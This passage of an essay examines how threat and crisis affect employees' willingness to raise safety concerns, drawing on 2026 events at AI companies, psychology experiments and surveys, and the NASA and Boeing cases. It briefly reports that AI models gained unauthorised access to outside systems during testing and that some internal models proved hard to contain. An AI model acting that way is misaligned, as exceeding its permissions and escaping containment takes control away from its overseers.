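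An outside threat had clearly not silenced these two, and there is no sign that Anthropic punished them. But they are senior, and Amodei has said similar things about AI's dangers. Anthropic's reply to Coxon was also mild. A spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that the company had always been open about "unprecedented risks", had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and wanted a lawful way for companies to pace their releases together. An employee who says that Anthropic should give up a particular model, or leave the race altogether, is asking for much more than one who says that AI might cause human extinction, which is close to company policy.

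The summer's incidents may also have made staff more outspoken. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, and its disclosure and OpenAI's came about a week apart. Marks cited such break-ins in his thread. By September the company had been through both an outside threat and a safety crisis, and the more recent safety crisis might have encouraged staff to speak even if the outside threat had discouraged them.

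Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If so, very powerful people are engaging in a mild form of preference falsification. Employees who rely on interviews would underestimate how worried their leaders are, and might see no point in raising a concern.

Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). The resignation can't fully explain their agreement, because Pachocki had argued for slowing down in a blog post two days before it. Nor did agreeing with the critics mean that the executives had stopped development, since OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

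In October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, alongside former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The current employees at the hearing represented their companies. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited others to come forward, confidentially if they preferred. One proposal would give whistleblowers a portion of the fines when AI companies break the law. It would do little for someone like Coxon, who thinks the problem is what the companies are doing within the law.

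### Fears about unreleased models

By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

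OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". It had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Both companies accepted that caution may be necessary, but neither responded to the employees who told Mills that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, or to those who feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

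The report is good evidence that people at both companies were discussing these dangers with one another, months after the Pentagon dispute at Anthropic and weeks after the dismissals at OpenAI, but weak evidence of how many were worried. Two dozen sources are a tiny part of two large workforces, some of the people Mills spoke to worked elsewhere, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to call a reporter.

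All of the sources were anonymous, whereas Hubinger had made a more frightening claim under his own name in September. Employees at these companies may find it easier to warn that AI could kill everyone than to accuse their managers of misjudging the next release. But the sources were also describing confidential models, which is reason enough to stay anonymous.

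## Experiments on threatened groups and surveys of workforces in crisis

Psychologists can threaten a group in a laboratory, and survey researchers can question the same employees before and after a shock, so both can observe people who stay silent as well as people who speak up. Neither has studied the staff of an AI company in a leadership crisis. Most of these researchers have found that threat makes people less willing to speak or groups less willing to listen, but a few found no effect or the opposite.

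### Threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that individuals, groups and organisations respond to threat in much the same way. They take in less information, because their attention narrows and they rely on fewer sources. Control also tightens, so fewer, more senior people make the decisions. Both changes push the group towards the response it knows best. On this account, a company that has always beaten its rivals by releasing products quickly would respond to a dangerous new rival by doing the same, and the few people in charge would hear little about the risks.

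Staw and colleagues thought that rigidity, or sticking to familiar responses, could help when a problem resembles earlier ones, but that it makes things worse when circumstances have changed so much that past experience no longer applies.

They predict that if a group's members believe the threat comes from outside and that they can beat it, the members will draw together, support their leaders and press one another to agree, while ignoring or playing down other views. If members instead blame the group's own failings, or expect to lose, cohesion (their attachment to the group and to one another) should fall, leaders should become less secure, control should loosen and dissent should appear. A government's attack on a company could therefore have the opposite effect from an accident that the staff blame on their own managers.

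Researchers who use the theory often neglect its assumptions. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the past four decades of research and concluded that it still isn't clear which kinds of threat make people rigid, or under what conditions.

The original evidence was also uneven. Staw and colleagues collected no data of their own, and much of the research they cited on individuals came from the 1940s and 1950s. The terms "threat" and "control" had different meanings across the studies they combined, and they acknowledged that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked.

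### Groupthink, and the trouble finding it

The psychologist Irving Janis had put more weight on cohesion. In 1972 he used the term "groupthink" for the extreme search for agreement he saw behind decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He expected it in close-knit groups that were under stress, cut off from outside experts and led by someone who pushed a favoured solution. Members of such a group keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who doesn't, and wrongly believe that everyone agrees. Staw and colleagues pointed out that all of Janis's cases involved an external threat, so the threat might have triggered the groupthink.

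Groupthink became famous through case studies, but experimenters had difficulty reproducing it. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues reviewed six earlier experiments. These had found only limited signs of groupthink, and none showed that it led to worse decisions. Cohesion usually made no difference, and in one study groups of classmates shared more information than groups of strangers. The leader's behaviour mattered more. In two experiments, groups whose leaders were told to be directive proposed fewer solutions than groups whose leaders invited participation.

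Turner and colleagues suspected that the earlier experimenters hadn't threatened their participants. The students in those experiments had read about a school or business in crisis, but would suffer no consequences if they handled it badly.

### Three experiments with a camera

In their first experiment, Turner and colleagues put 180 undergraduates into groups of three and asked them to fix a problem on an assembly line, where work kept piling up in front of an ageing worker called Joe. The researchers scored the solutions from 1 to 7. Rotating the workers every hour earned a 7, while hiring extra workers, which the instructions ruled out, earned a 1. Groups tend to settle on moving Joe off the line, which earned a 3.

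To make a group cohesive, the experimenters gave its members name tags with a group name such as "Barracuda" and had them spend five minutes listing what they had in common. Members of the other groups got no name and listed their differences. To threaten a group, the experimenters set up a video camera and announced that they would use recordings of groups that functioned badly in university classes and corporate training.

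| Group | Average score of chosen solution | Average score of rejected ideas |
|---|---|---|
| No threat, low cohesion | 2.32 | 2.58 |
| No threat, high cohesion | 3.40 | 2.02 |
| Threat, low cohesion | 3.87 | 2.43 |
| Threat, high cohesion | 2.39 | 2.93 |

Cohesion raised the average score by 1.08 points without a threat and lowered it by 1.48 points with one, a pattern the earlier experiments had failed to find. But the difference between cohesive groups with and without a threat (2.39 against 3.40) wasn't statistically significant.

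The scores for rejected ideas are odd, and I think more interesting than the headline result.

Cohesive groups under threat rejected ideas that scored 2.93 on average, better than the solutions they adopted. If the result is real, it would suggest that these groups failed because they passed over their members' better ideas, not because members kept those ideas quiet. The evidence is thin, because the pattern fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance and groups with neither threat nor cohesion also rejected better ideas than they chose.

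The members' own reports also give little evidence that they kept quiet. Members of cohesive groups said they felt more comfortable raising disagreements than members of the other groups did, and members under threat were, if anything, slightly less annoyed by dissenters. But people in a group that suppresses dissent may not notice that it does. Janis thought that a group could allow harmless objections and then wrongly believe that it welcomed criticism.

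The groups with names and name tags also hadn't rated themselves as more cohesive than the others, so the five-minute exercise may not have worked. Turner and colleagues repeated the exercise in a second experiment with 72 students and better questionnaires, and this time the groups' ratings clearly differed.

All 41 groups in the third experiment did the cohesion exercise. Groups that faced no threat scored 3.66 on average and groups that faced only a threat scored 2.17, which replicated the main result. A third set of groups faced the same threat while synthesiser music played in the background. The experimenters told these groups that the music would probably harm their performance, and put up a sign about it in view of the camera. The music had made no difference to groups in an earlier trial. The threatened groups with this excuse scored 3.68, about the same as the groups that faced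 no threat.

Turner and colleagues concluded that threatened groups make poor decisions because they are trying to protect their image. People who fear failing in public sometimes handicap themselves so that they can blame something other than their own ability. A group that can already blame the music doesn't need to do this and can concentrate on the problem.

By analogy, a company might learn more after an accident if its engineers knew that admitting a flaw wouldn't disgrace their team. Turner and colleagues also warned that bringing in outside experts or appointing a devil's advocate could backfire if it made the group feel more exposed. That is a reason to introduce outside evaluators carefully, but it hardly justifies excluding them.

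These experiments were very different from work at a real company. The students had no boss, so the experiments couldn't test whether threat moves decisions up a hierarchy. Nobody's job or savings were at stake, and most groups finished within about half an hour.

### How threatened groups treat their critics

People usually take criticism of their group better from a fellow member than from an outsider who makes the same points. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. It gives employees who raise safety concerns an advantage over journalists and campaigners.

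Employees who criticise their company may lose their advantage over outside critics during a crisis, when they most need it. *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) reports three experiments in which members were no more persuasive than outsiders once the audience felt that the group was under threat. The results suggest that threat made people suspicious of the critic's motives. People might ordinarily assume that a colleague who criticises the company wants to improve it, but be less sure when the company is under threat.

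Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2010), in *United we stand*, found something similar in Indonesia. They gave Muslims an interview that criticised Muslims, and attributed it to either a Muslim or a Christian. Half the participants had first read about intense conflict between the two religions, while the others had read a neutral article. Those who had read about the conflict judged the Muslim critic more harshly, to the point that they no longer favoured the Muslim critic over the Christian one.

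The two studies differ on the reason. In Indonesia, reading about the conflict changed neither the motives that participants attributed to the critic nor how far they agreed with the criticism. A threatened group might therefore turn against a critic while finding the argument as convincing as it would have otherwise. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants organisations to heed warnings, though the people who give them may still face hostility.

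Critics also lose goodwill when they take their criticism outside the group. Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005), in *Keeping it in-house*, found that people thought it less appropriate for members to criticise their group in front of another group. Adelman and Verkuyten (2020), in *Rules of engagement*, found that people preferred internal criticism even when their own group wasn't the target, because they considered internal critics more constructive and expert. A safety researcher who talks to a newspaper probably loses some of an insider's advantage, although one whose managers have stopped listening may have little of it left.

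In the two studies reported in *Responses to Within-Group Criticism*, people reacted worse to criticism from members who had previously broken one of the group's norms, partly because they doubted how attached these critics were to the group.

Adelman and Dasgupta found that reminders of the importance of dissent and free speech made criticism more persuasive, even under high threat. Companies could easily try this, but it may work less well on employees than on participants in an experiment, who have little reason to doubt the reminder. Employees who have just seen a colleague dismissed after raising concerns might not believe a memo about how much the company values dissent.

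### Why loyal members sometimes object

Attachment to a group can also lead people to challenge it. *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (Packer, 2008) distinguishes members who break with a group's norms to change them from members who do so because they are distancing themselves from the group. Strongly attached members usually conform. But when they think a norm is harming the group, they have the most reason to fight it, because they care most about what happens to the group.

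Packer and Chasteen (2010) supported this with four studies in *Loyal Deviance*. Strongly attached members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. *To dissent and protect* reports a similar result among US Republicans who disagreed with their party's prevailing opinion. When that opinion made them fear for the party's future, strongly attached Republicans were more willing to dissent than weakly attached ones. Devoted employees should therefore be more likely to object to a product launch they think could ruin the company than to one they merely dislike.

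Timing may matter as well. According to *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions*, strongly attached members want their group to be stable in the short term and to improve in the long term, and these goals conflict when they are deciding whether to object. In two experiments, strongly attached members were more willing to dissent than weakly attached ones when the researchers put them in a frame of mind that favours long-term goals. A crisis that forces everyone to concentrate on the next few days could therefore make strongly attached employees less willing to object than they would be a year later. This is an inference, since the experiments didn't involve a crisis.

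Much of this research measures how willing people say they are to dissent, and saying so carries no risk. It is still evidence that a cohesive workforce can dissent. Whether it does seems to depend on whether its most committed members think the danger to the organisation comes from outside or from its own conduct.

### Seven surveys around a lockdown

The best evidence from a real crisis comes from Janardhanan, Bindl and Stride (2022), in *Impact of collective affect on employee voice at onset of crisis*. They had been surveying employees of various UK organisations for a year when the Covid-19 pandemic arrived, so they didn't have to rely on employees' memories of how often they had spoken up before it.

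The researchers carried out five surveys between March 2019 and February 2020, and two more in April and May 2020, roughly two and six weeks into the country's first lockdown. Each time, employees rated how much they had raised ideas and problems with their manager over the previous two weeks, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("a great deal"). The analysis covers 359 people who worked for the same employer from just before the lockdown until the end of the study.

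Voice was stable in the months before the lockdown and then declined, with a slope of -0.11 on the five-point scale. If that is the change from one survey to the next, as is usual in this kind of model, voice had fallen by about 0.2 points by early May. The average would fall by the same amount if one employee in five dropped a full point and the rest didn't change. The decline is statistically clear but too small for most of these employees to have gone silent.

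Voice declined less among employees who felt that their colleagues valued their skills and ideas. Other things being equal, someone who felt more respected by one point on a five-point scale had a slope 0.13 higher, enough to cancel the average decline. Employees also kept speaking up more where the people around them seemed calm or enthusiastic, partly because they felt more respected there. The link between a positive mood and feeling respected was strongest in organisations that had little to gain from the pandemic.

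It isn't certain that respect kept people talking. Janardhanan and colleagues measured respect in April, after the decline could have begun, and employees who kept making suggestions may have felt respected because managers responded to them.

All the answers were self-reports, so a change in how people judged their own behaviour would look like a change in the behaviour. The study also had no control group, because the whole country went into lockdown together. Many employees suddenly saw much less of their managers and may have said less for that reason alone. Janardhanan and colleagues explained the decline by anxiety and by uncertainty over how managers would react, but the surveys they analysed measured neither. The analysis left out people who changed employers, so it can't show whether the most outspoken had left.

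The pandemic also came from outside, so nobody had to choose between rival bosses or decide whether their own company had caused it. The last survey took place only about seven weeks after the lockdown began, when many people were still improvising. Janardhanan and colleagues acknowledged that employees might later find new ways to communicate.

However, they treated the first survey separately because they expected employees to be speaking up a little more than usual while organisations prepared for Brexit, which was then weeks away. So they too assumed that an approaching upheaval can increase voice when organisations need to prepare for it.

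### Job insecurity, layoffs and a long depression

Most employees in a crisis worry about their jobs, which could plausibly make them speak up less or more. They may avoid anything that could annoy a manager, or they may offer more ideas to help save the company or make themselves look worth keeping. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Downsizing changes in the work environment for creativity*, considered layoffs a clear case of the kind of threat Staw and colleagues described, which would favour the first possibility.

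In *Speaking up when feeling job insecure*, Schreurs, Guenter and colleagues (2015) surveyed 232 employees whose organisations were going through change, mostly in Britain and the United States. Employees who felt more insecure reported speaking up less, even after the researchers allowed for how open to suggestions each work group was. The standardised coefficient was -0.29, so an employee whose insecurity was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.25 points lower on a five-point scale of speaking up. The negative link was weaker among people strongly motivated by rewards, but the researchers had expected insecurity to encourage that group to speak up.

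This was a single survey, so the causation could run the other way, with people who seldom speak up feeling easier to dismiss. Other findings differ. Schreurs and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Magnus Sverke and Johnny Hellgren in which insecure employees spoke up more. *Behavioral Reactions to Job Insecurity Climate Perceptions*, published in 2023, reports no significant link between speaking up and a shared sense that jobs were at risk. On balance, the evidence suggests that insecure employees speak up less, but not strongly enough to assume this of any particular company.

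*Speaking up under constraints*, a study from July 2026, comes closer to safety dissent by looking at when young construction workers raise safety concerns. Job insecurity was often part of the combinations of circumstances that went with silence. But some workers with insecure jobs spoke up even though they expected negative consequences. They had a good deal of control over their work, were skilled at handling workplace politics and felt safe taking risks with the people around them. Senior AI researchers may well have that control and political skill, but a crisis could take away their sense of safety.

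Insecure workers may also hide accidents. Janardhanan and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Ilias Livanos and Alexandros Zangelidis as evidence that employees under threat report fewer accidents and errors to protect their reputation with their manager. An organisation could therefore look safer during a crisis even as it becomes more dangerous.

All of these studies are about workers who were worried at one moment or over a fairly short period. In *Do not say a word!*, Prouska and Psychogios followed a crisis that lasted years. They interviewed employees of 48 small Greek firms between late 2010 and early 2012, near the start of the country's economic collapse, and returned in 2014 and 2015, when it had become much worse. Each round had 63 interviewees, with some replacements for people who had left.

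In the first round, some employees kept quiet out of support for the firm. They thought the crisis would be short and were willing to put up with pay cuts and unpaid overtime until it ended. Others feared that managers would label them troublemakers or hold speaking up against them in appraisals. Many kept quiet because their colleagues did. By the second round, the goodwill had largely given way to a belief that speaking up was pointless. The fears had also become more serious, and people now worried about losing wages or their job.

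The interviewers asked about situations that made it hard to speak, so they were bound to hear more about silence than about speaking up. The unspoken complaints mostly concerned pay, hours and working conditions, and few of the firms had a union. The study adds evidence that silence can outlast its original cause. An employee who holds back for a few weeks to help the company through an emergency may find, when the emergency drags on, that nobody is in the habit of objecting any more.

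### What carries over to a leadership crisis

In a leadership crisis, members have to decide who counts as an outsider. The OpenAI employees who signed the 2023 letter treated their own board as the threat and evidently thought they could beat it. Staff then united behind the chief executive and pressed one another to agree, as Staw and colleagues would predict. If the employees had blamed the chief executive instead, the same theory would have predicted open dissent. The theory therefore can't predict how a leadership crisis will affect dissent unless we know whom the members blame.

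The surveys of insecure workers are a poorer guide. Greek employees who had few other job options learned that speaking up was useless, whereas OpenAI's staff had offers from rivals and learned that they could overrule a board. *Voice vs. silence* argues that fear should make employees speak up less and hope more. People who have just won such a fight have some reason to be hopeful, but those who privately wanted the other side to win do not.

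The research on critics probably carries over best, because it depends on suspicion, which a fight over who runs a company creates in abundance. Concerns from employees who refused to declare their loyalty during the crisis should be received worst, because those employees had already broken a norm. Those who did declare it should find it easier to criticise the leader afterwards, since it is hard to accuse them of having wanted him gone. A company could test this by comparing how managers respond to similar concerns from the two groups.

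A leader who survives a challenge can make dissent easier or harder afterward. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention*, published in October 2026, lists the management practices that researchers most often link to silence, including treating dissent as disloyalty in evaluations and promotions. A leader who has just survived a challenge will be tempted to do this, and could do it without ever punishing anyone for a safety objection, by promoting the people who were most loyal.

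Even so, Packer's account suggests that the employees who fought hardest to save the organisation may be the first to object if they later decide that its leader is endangering it. Nobody has tracked such people for long enough to find out. Turner's experiment ended after the students' discussion, and the lockdown surveys stopped after about seven weeks, whereas Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI six months after the staff had won.

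## NASA and Boeing: safety objections after fatal accidents

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had advised against launching it. The agency reorganised its safety staff, but 17 years later it lost Columbia after engineers had asked in vain for images of possible damage. Boeing gave employees new ways to report safety concerns after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. Because each organisation failed again, we can check how well the changes it made after the first failure lasted. Many of the changes at both organisations were weaker in practice than on paper, though NASA handled one objection in 2006 very openly.

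### Two shuttles, 17 years apart

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, letting hot gas escape. NASA managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers conferred among themselves and withdrew it. NASA launched the shuttle, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

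Thiokol's engineers voiced their doubts about launching Challenger, although the disaster is often used as an example of groupthink. They raised objections the night before with people who could have stopped the launch, but they lost the argument. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard that Thiokol had first advised against launching.

A presidential commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, and NASA created one. This was sensible, because an earlier warning had never reached the agency's leaders. But safety staff across NASA still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

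In 2003 NASA officials told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, this claim "did not reflect reality", and safety staff in the shuttle programme had often accepted critical risks without evidence to support the decision.

Columbia had launched that January. After 82 seconds, a suitcase-sized piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers could see the impact in launch footage but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. NASA engineers and managers made three separate requests for images of the shuttle in orbit, according to the board's account of the flight, which Spaceflight Now published. The board also counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. Furniss reports that bureaucracy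 kept NASA from accepting an offer of images from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which supplied the US government with satellite pictures. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts, and nobody knows whether images would have saved them.

Rodney Rocha was the most persistent of the engineers. Four days into the flight, he emailed to ask whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing, and nobody answered, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. He later drafted an angrier message that called the failure to ask for outside help with images "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told the investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. In *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, Rocha (2011) later presented the accident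 as a lesson for other engineers.

Rocha went from speaking up to staying silent within days, and there is no sign that anyone had threatened him. He deferred to managers who had turned down his request, so a hotline for people who fear retaliation would have done little for him.

NASA normally required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but in both accidents managers in effect asked them to show that it was unsafe. Without images, the Columbia engineers couldn't prove that the wing had serious damage, and they couldn't get images without better evidence of serious damage.

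This evidence doesn't show how long NASA stayed receptive after Challenger. It could have been two years or ten, since nobody counted the objections that engineers raised or withheld between Challenger and Columbia. The board did establish that the reforms were not working in January 2003, even though NASA's leaders believed they were.

### A recorded "no-go" in 2006

The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, blamed the second accident partly on "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", Warwick reports. The board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before it flew the shuttle again.

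The second flight after Columbia was a good test of how NASA now treated objections. In June 2006 the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, refused to approve the launch of Discovery because they were worried about foam on the "ice-frost ramps", which covered metal fittings on the fuel tank. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that NASA had formally classified the risk as "probable/catastrophic". This meant engineers thought foam would probably cause catastrophic damage if NASA flew about 100 missions with the same ramps. No shuttle had flown with a system in that category.

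If an official dissented at the flight readiness review, O'Connor explained, NASA's rules normally required another review at a higher level, because the programme's managers couldn't accept the risk themselves. This time the administrator, Michael Griffin, attended the review and formally accepted the risk there. O'Connor and Scolese each added a handwritten note to the flight certificate, recording that they were "no-go" but didn't object to Griffin's decision to proceed.

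Griffin thought the engineers had classified the risk too severely. He also argued that the foam didn't directly threaten the crew, because astronauts on a damaged shuttle could shelter in the International Space Station until another shuttle came for them. NASA had only about 17 flights left before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, and it needed them to finish building the station.

Some rough arithmetic shows how reasonable people could disagree. Suppose that "probable" meant a 50% chance of catastrophic damage over 100 flights. The chance on any one flight would be

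1 − 0.5^(1/100) ≈ 0.7%

and the chance over the remaining 17 flights would be

1 − 0.5^(17/100) ≈ 11%

An 11% chance of losing another shuttle is a strong reason to fix the ramps first, but it is easier to accept a 0.7% chance on the next flight, with a rescue plan for the crew, if waiting could mean leaving the station unfinished.

O'Connor acknowledged that the rescue plan had a weakness, because the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps and NASA wouldn't have had time to change them. Even so, he and Scolese accepted that the crew could return safely, and they repeated this in a joint statement (NASA, 2006). O'Connor told reporters "I was no go. Period," but he wasn't prepared to "throw [his] badge down" over it.

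Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July, according to NASA's *STS-121*. The safe landing is almost no evidence that Griffin was right, because even with a 0.7% risk the shuttle would have come back undamaged more than 99% of the time.

NASA's experience shows that an organisation can become much better at hearing safety objections and still go ahead as planned. In 1986 the officials who approved the launch never heard about the engineers' objection. In 2006 the head of the agency listened to two days of what he called "intensive and spirited exchange", according to *STS-121 Crew To Fly July 1*, and then defended his decision in public. O'Connor and Scolese wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before the flight, but NASA flew with the old ones.

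An agency that gave in to every objection would never launch anything, but an overruled objection can still be useful. O'Connor said he had voted no partly to make sure that the decision was made at the highest level, and it was.

The case is weaker evidence about other NASA employees, because O'Connor and Scolese were among the agency's most senior officials and it was their job to object if they thought a flight was too risky. Colleagues could see that neither man suffered for objecting, since Scolese became associate administrator the following year and O'Connor stayed in his post until 2011. That might have encouraged a junior engineer like Rocha, but he would still have had to get an objection as far as the review.

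### Boeing's new channels, five years on

After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing set up a board committee on safety in 2019, had all its engineers report up to the chief engineer, and opened Speak Up, an online portal where employees can report concerns confidentially. It followed these with a campaign called "Seek, Speak & Listen". In 2022 the company appointed an ombudsperson for "unit members", the roughly 1,000 people who approve designs and carry out inspections for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing pays these people, but they sometimes have to refuse what it wants.

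Early signs at Boeing were poor. In a 2021 FAA survey, 35% of Boeing respondents raised concerns about conflicts of interest or a lack of independence (Levin, *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*).

Congress had meanwhile ordered an independent expert review, whose conclusions appeared in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The experts met from March 2023 to February 2024, so most of their work came before the door-plug failure. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and drew on over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees.

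The panel found that employees didn't trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their manager. A report could be investigated by a manager in the employee's own chain of command who also decided their pay and promotion. Employees who reported a problem often never learned the outcome. Boeing had reorganised the unit members to protect them from pressure, which the panel considered an improvement, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their leaders treated them differently or made changes to their assignments that they hadn't requested.

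Telling a manager about a concern is a form of voice, and it may well be the quickest way to get something fixed. But the panel couldn't establish whether managers recorded or resolved these concerns, and many never reached Boeing's safety management system, which is supposed to detect patterns across the company. If ten mechanics at different sites each told a manager about the same fault, Boeing might not have realised it had ten reports.

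The panel's methods were mostly qualitative, so it couldn't say what share of employees feared retaliation. Interviewees may have understated their fear, because some mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. But employees at every level openly doubted that the new safety programme would last. James Reason, a scholar of industrial accidents whom the panel quoted, gives their doubts some support. He wrote in 1997 that a bad accident can convert an organisation to the "safety faith", but that such conversions are all too often short-lived.

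### What a sixfold rise in reports means

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died, but it was Boeing's second safety crisis in six years, and employees responded by filing many more reports. Speak Up submissions rose by more than 500% in January and February compared with the same months of 2023, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024). Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) gives a rise of 220% for 2024 as a whole. Boeing later said on its website that reporting had "nearly quadrupled" between 2023 and 2025, which it took as a sign of growing trust.

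These percentages are more informative together than separately. If employees filed the 2023 reports at a steady rate, and all three figures refer to Speak Up, the monthly rate looked roughly like this:

| Period | Reports per month (2023 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 |
| January–February 2024 | over 600 |
| March–December 2024 | about 260 |
| 2025 | just under 400 |

The initial burst of reports faded within months, but reports settled at well over double their old level and then rose again. The exact figures depend on when the burst ended. Fox Business' *Boeing's tip line submissions were up 500% on the year* applies the 500% to the whole first quarter, which would put the rest of 2024 at about 230. Either way, the rise lasted much longer than news coverage of the accident.

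AirInsight's *The Daily Boeing* (2024) asked whether this was a change in culture or "a rash of concerns" after the accident. There are more possibilities than these two. The number of reports is itself a product:

reports = problems noticed × share that employees report × share of those that go through Speak Up

Any of the three could have risen. Boeing might have had more defects, or employees might have been looking harder for them, especially as the company stopped work at its sites to discuss safety and quality. Employees might have become more willing to report what they saw. Or they might have reported as much as before, but through the portal instead of to their manager. The last explanation is quite plausible, because Boeing's spokesperson attributed the increase to heavier promotion of Speak Up, and the panel had just found that employees were avoiding the portal. A sixfold increase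 doesn't require a dramatic change in any one factor, since three increases of about 82% would multiply to produce it.

Reports to the regulator also rose, although Boeing wasn't promoting those. Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024) gives 126 tips about Boeing between 5 January and the end of May, against 11 in all of 2023. That is about 28 times the monthly rate, so a publicised company portal can't be the whole explanation for the rise in reports. But 11 is a very small base, and the intense press coverage may have reminded people that the FAA takes tips. Some of the new informants may also have gone to the FAA because they had given up on Boeing.

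The retaliation complaints of that spring suggest why some might have done so. In April 2024 Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer, alleged that Boeing took shortcuts when joining sections of the 787's fuselage. He told a Senate subcommittee that managers had threatened him and moved him to another aircraft programme for objecting. Boeing stood by the 787. *Boeing fights off fresh whistleblower allegations* (Koenig, 2024) reports that the company also said internal reports had "exploded" and that it welcomed the increase. These claims don't contradict each other, since most of what Salehpour described happened before the door-plug failure. For the same reason, his account is poor evidence of how Boeing treated people who spoke up afterwards.

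A yearly survey of the unit members, which an outside company runs for Boeing under FAA oversight, gives better evidence on that. The share who felt that someone had interfered with their work in the previous 12 months fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. Unlike a count of reports, the survey includes people who never reported anything. But a third of the 900 or so employees who received the 2024 survey didn't answer it. If interference was twice as common among them as among those who did, the true figure for 2024 was about 12%. The unit members also have a legal duty to be independent and their own ombudsperson, so they may feel much safer than the mechanics on the assembly line.

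### Boeing in 2026

Boeing did act on two of the panel's most specific criticisms. It no longer assigns a Speak Up report to the direct manager of the person who made it, and employees can now track their reports. These changes came after the second crisis, five years after Boeing opened the Speak Up portal.

The company's more recent figures mostly measure morale. Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026) reported that 79% of employees were proud to work there, up 12 percentage points. In a November 2025 survey, 76% felt engaged, according to Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026). These figures are good evidence of cohesion, but they don't show whether employees are willing to report a colleague's mistake.

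Boeing's ethics office, which takes complaints of many kinds, received 4,624 requests for an investigation in the year to October 2025, according to the sustainability report. About 28% lacked enough information to investigate, and Boeing reports a substantiation rate of 42%. If Boeing published such figures for safety concerns over several years, they could help explain the rise in Speak Up reports. The substantiated share would probably fall if employees were reporting more because they had become less hesitant about minor or uncertain problems, but probably not if there were simply more defects.

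Retaliation claims have also continued. In the summer of 2026, a former manager sued Wisk, Boeing's air-taxi subsidiary. The suit alleges that Wisk cut FAA-required software testing to meet a deadline, then fired the manager for reporting it internally (Popa, 2026, *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*). *Former Wisk Manager Sues Over Alleged eVTOL Software Testing Issues* (Walsh, 2026) also covers the claim. This is one side's account, and Wisk doesn't build airliners, so the suit is weak evidence about the factories where the door plug came from.

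Boeing may find it harder to welcome safety objections as it increases production, because each one might delay a delivery. It is easier to welcome them when a regulator has capped output, as the FAA did after the door-plug failure. Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, has emphasised protecting employees who report concerns during the increase, according to *Boeing-Sicherheitschef will Beschäftigte beim Melden von Bedenken schützen*. It is also too early to tell whether OpenAI will stay open to outside evaluators, because its openness after its 2026 break-in is only months old.

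### A dissent process that doesn't wait for an accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants, has had a formal process for dissent since around 1976, according to a history it published. The history suggests that the agency created the process, called "differing professional opinions", in response to some employees raising technical concerns in public. The process has operated ever since, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

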